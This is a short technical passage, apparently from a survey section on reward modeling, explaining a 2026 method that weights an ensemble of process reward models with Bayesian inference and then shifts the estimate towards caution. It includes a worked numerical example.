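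*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies variational inference to process rewards, which estimate the probability that a partly finished solution will lead to a correct answer. The method trains an ensemble of reward models and infers how much to trust each one at a given step. Suppose one member predicts a success rate of 0.8 and another 0.4, and two of four sampled continuations succeed. Starting from equal weights, Bayes' theorem gives the first member a weight of 0.31 and the second 0.69, for a weighted average prediction of 0.52. A network trained with an ELBO learns to predict such weights for new problems, where no sampled continuations are available.

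A second step shifts weight towards the lower predictions, because the model solving the problems may be weaker than the one that produced the training data. In the example, a moderate setting lowers the estimate from 0.52 to 0.47. Qiao and colleagues call this step a Bayesian update too, but it uses no new data and is a deliberate bias towards caution. They infer a success probability, which anyone can check by sampling more continuations, unlike the rewards in the rest of this section, which can't be observed directly however much one samples from a model.
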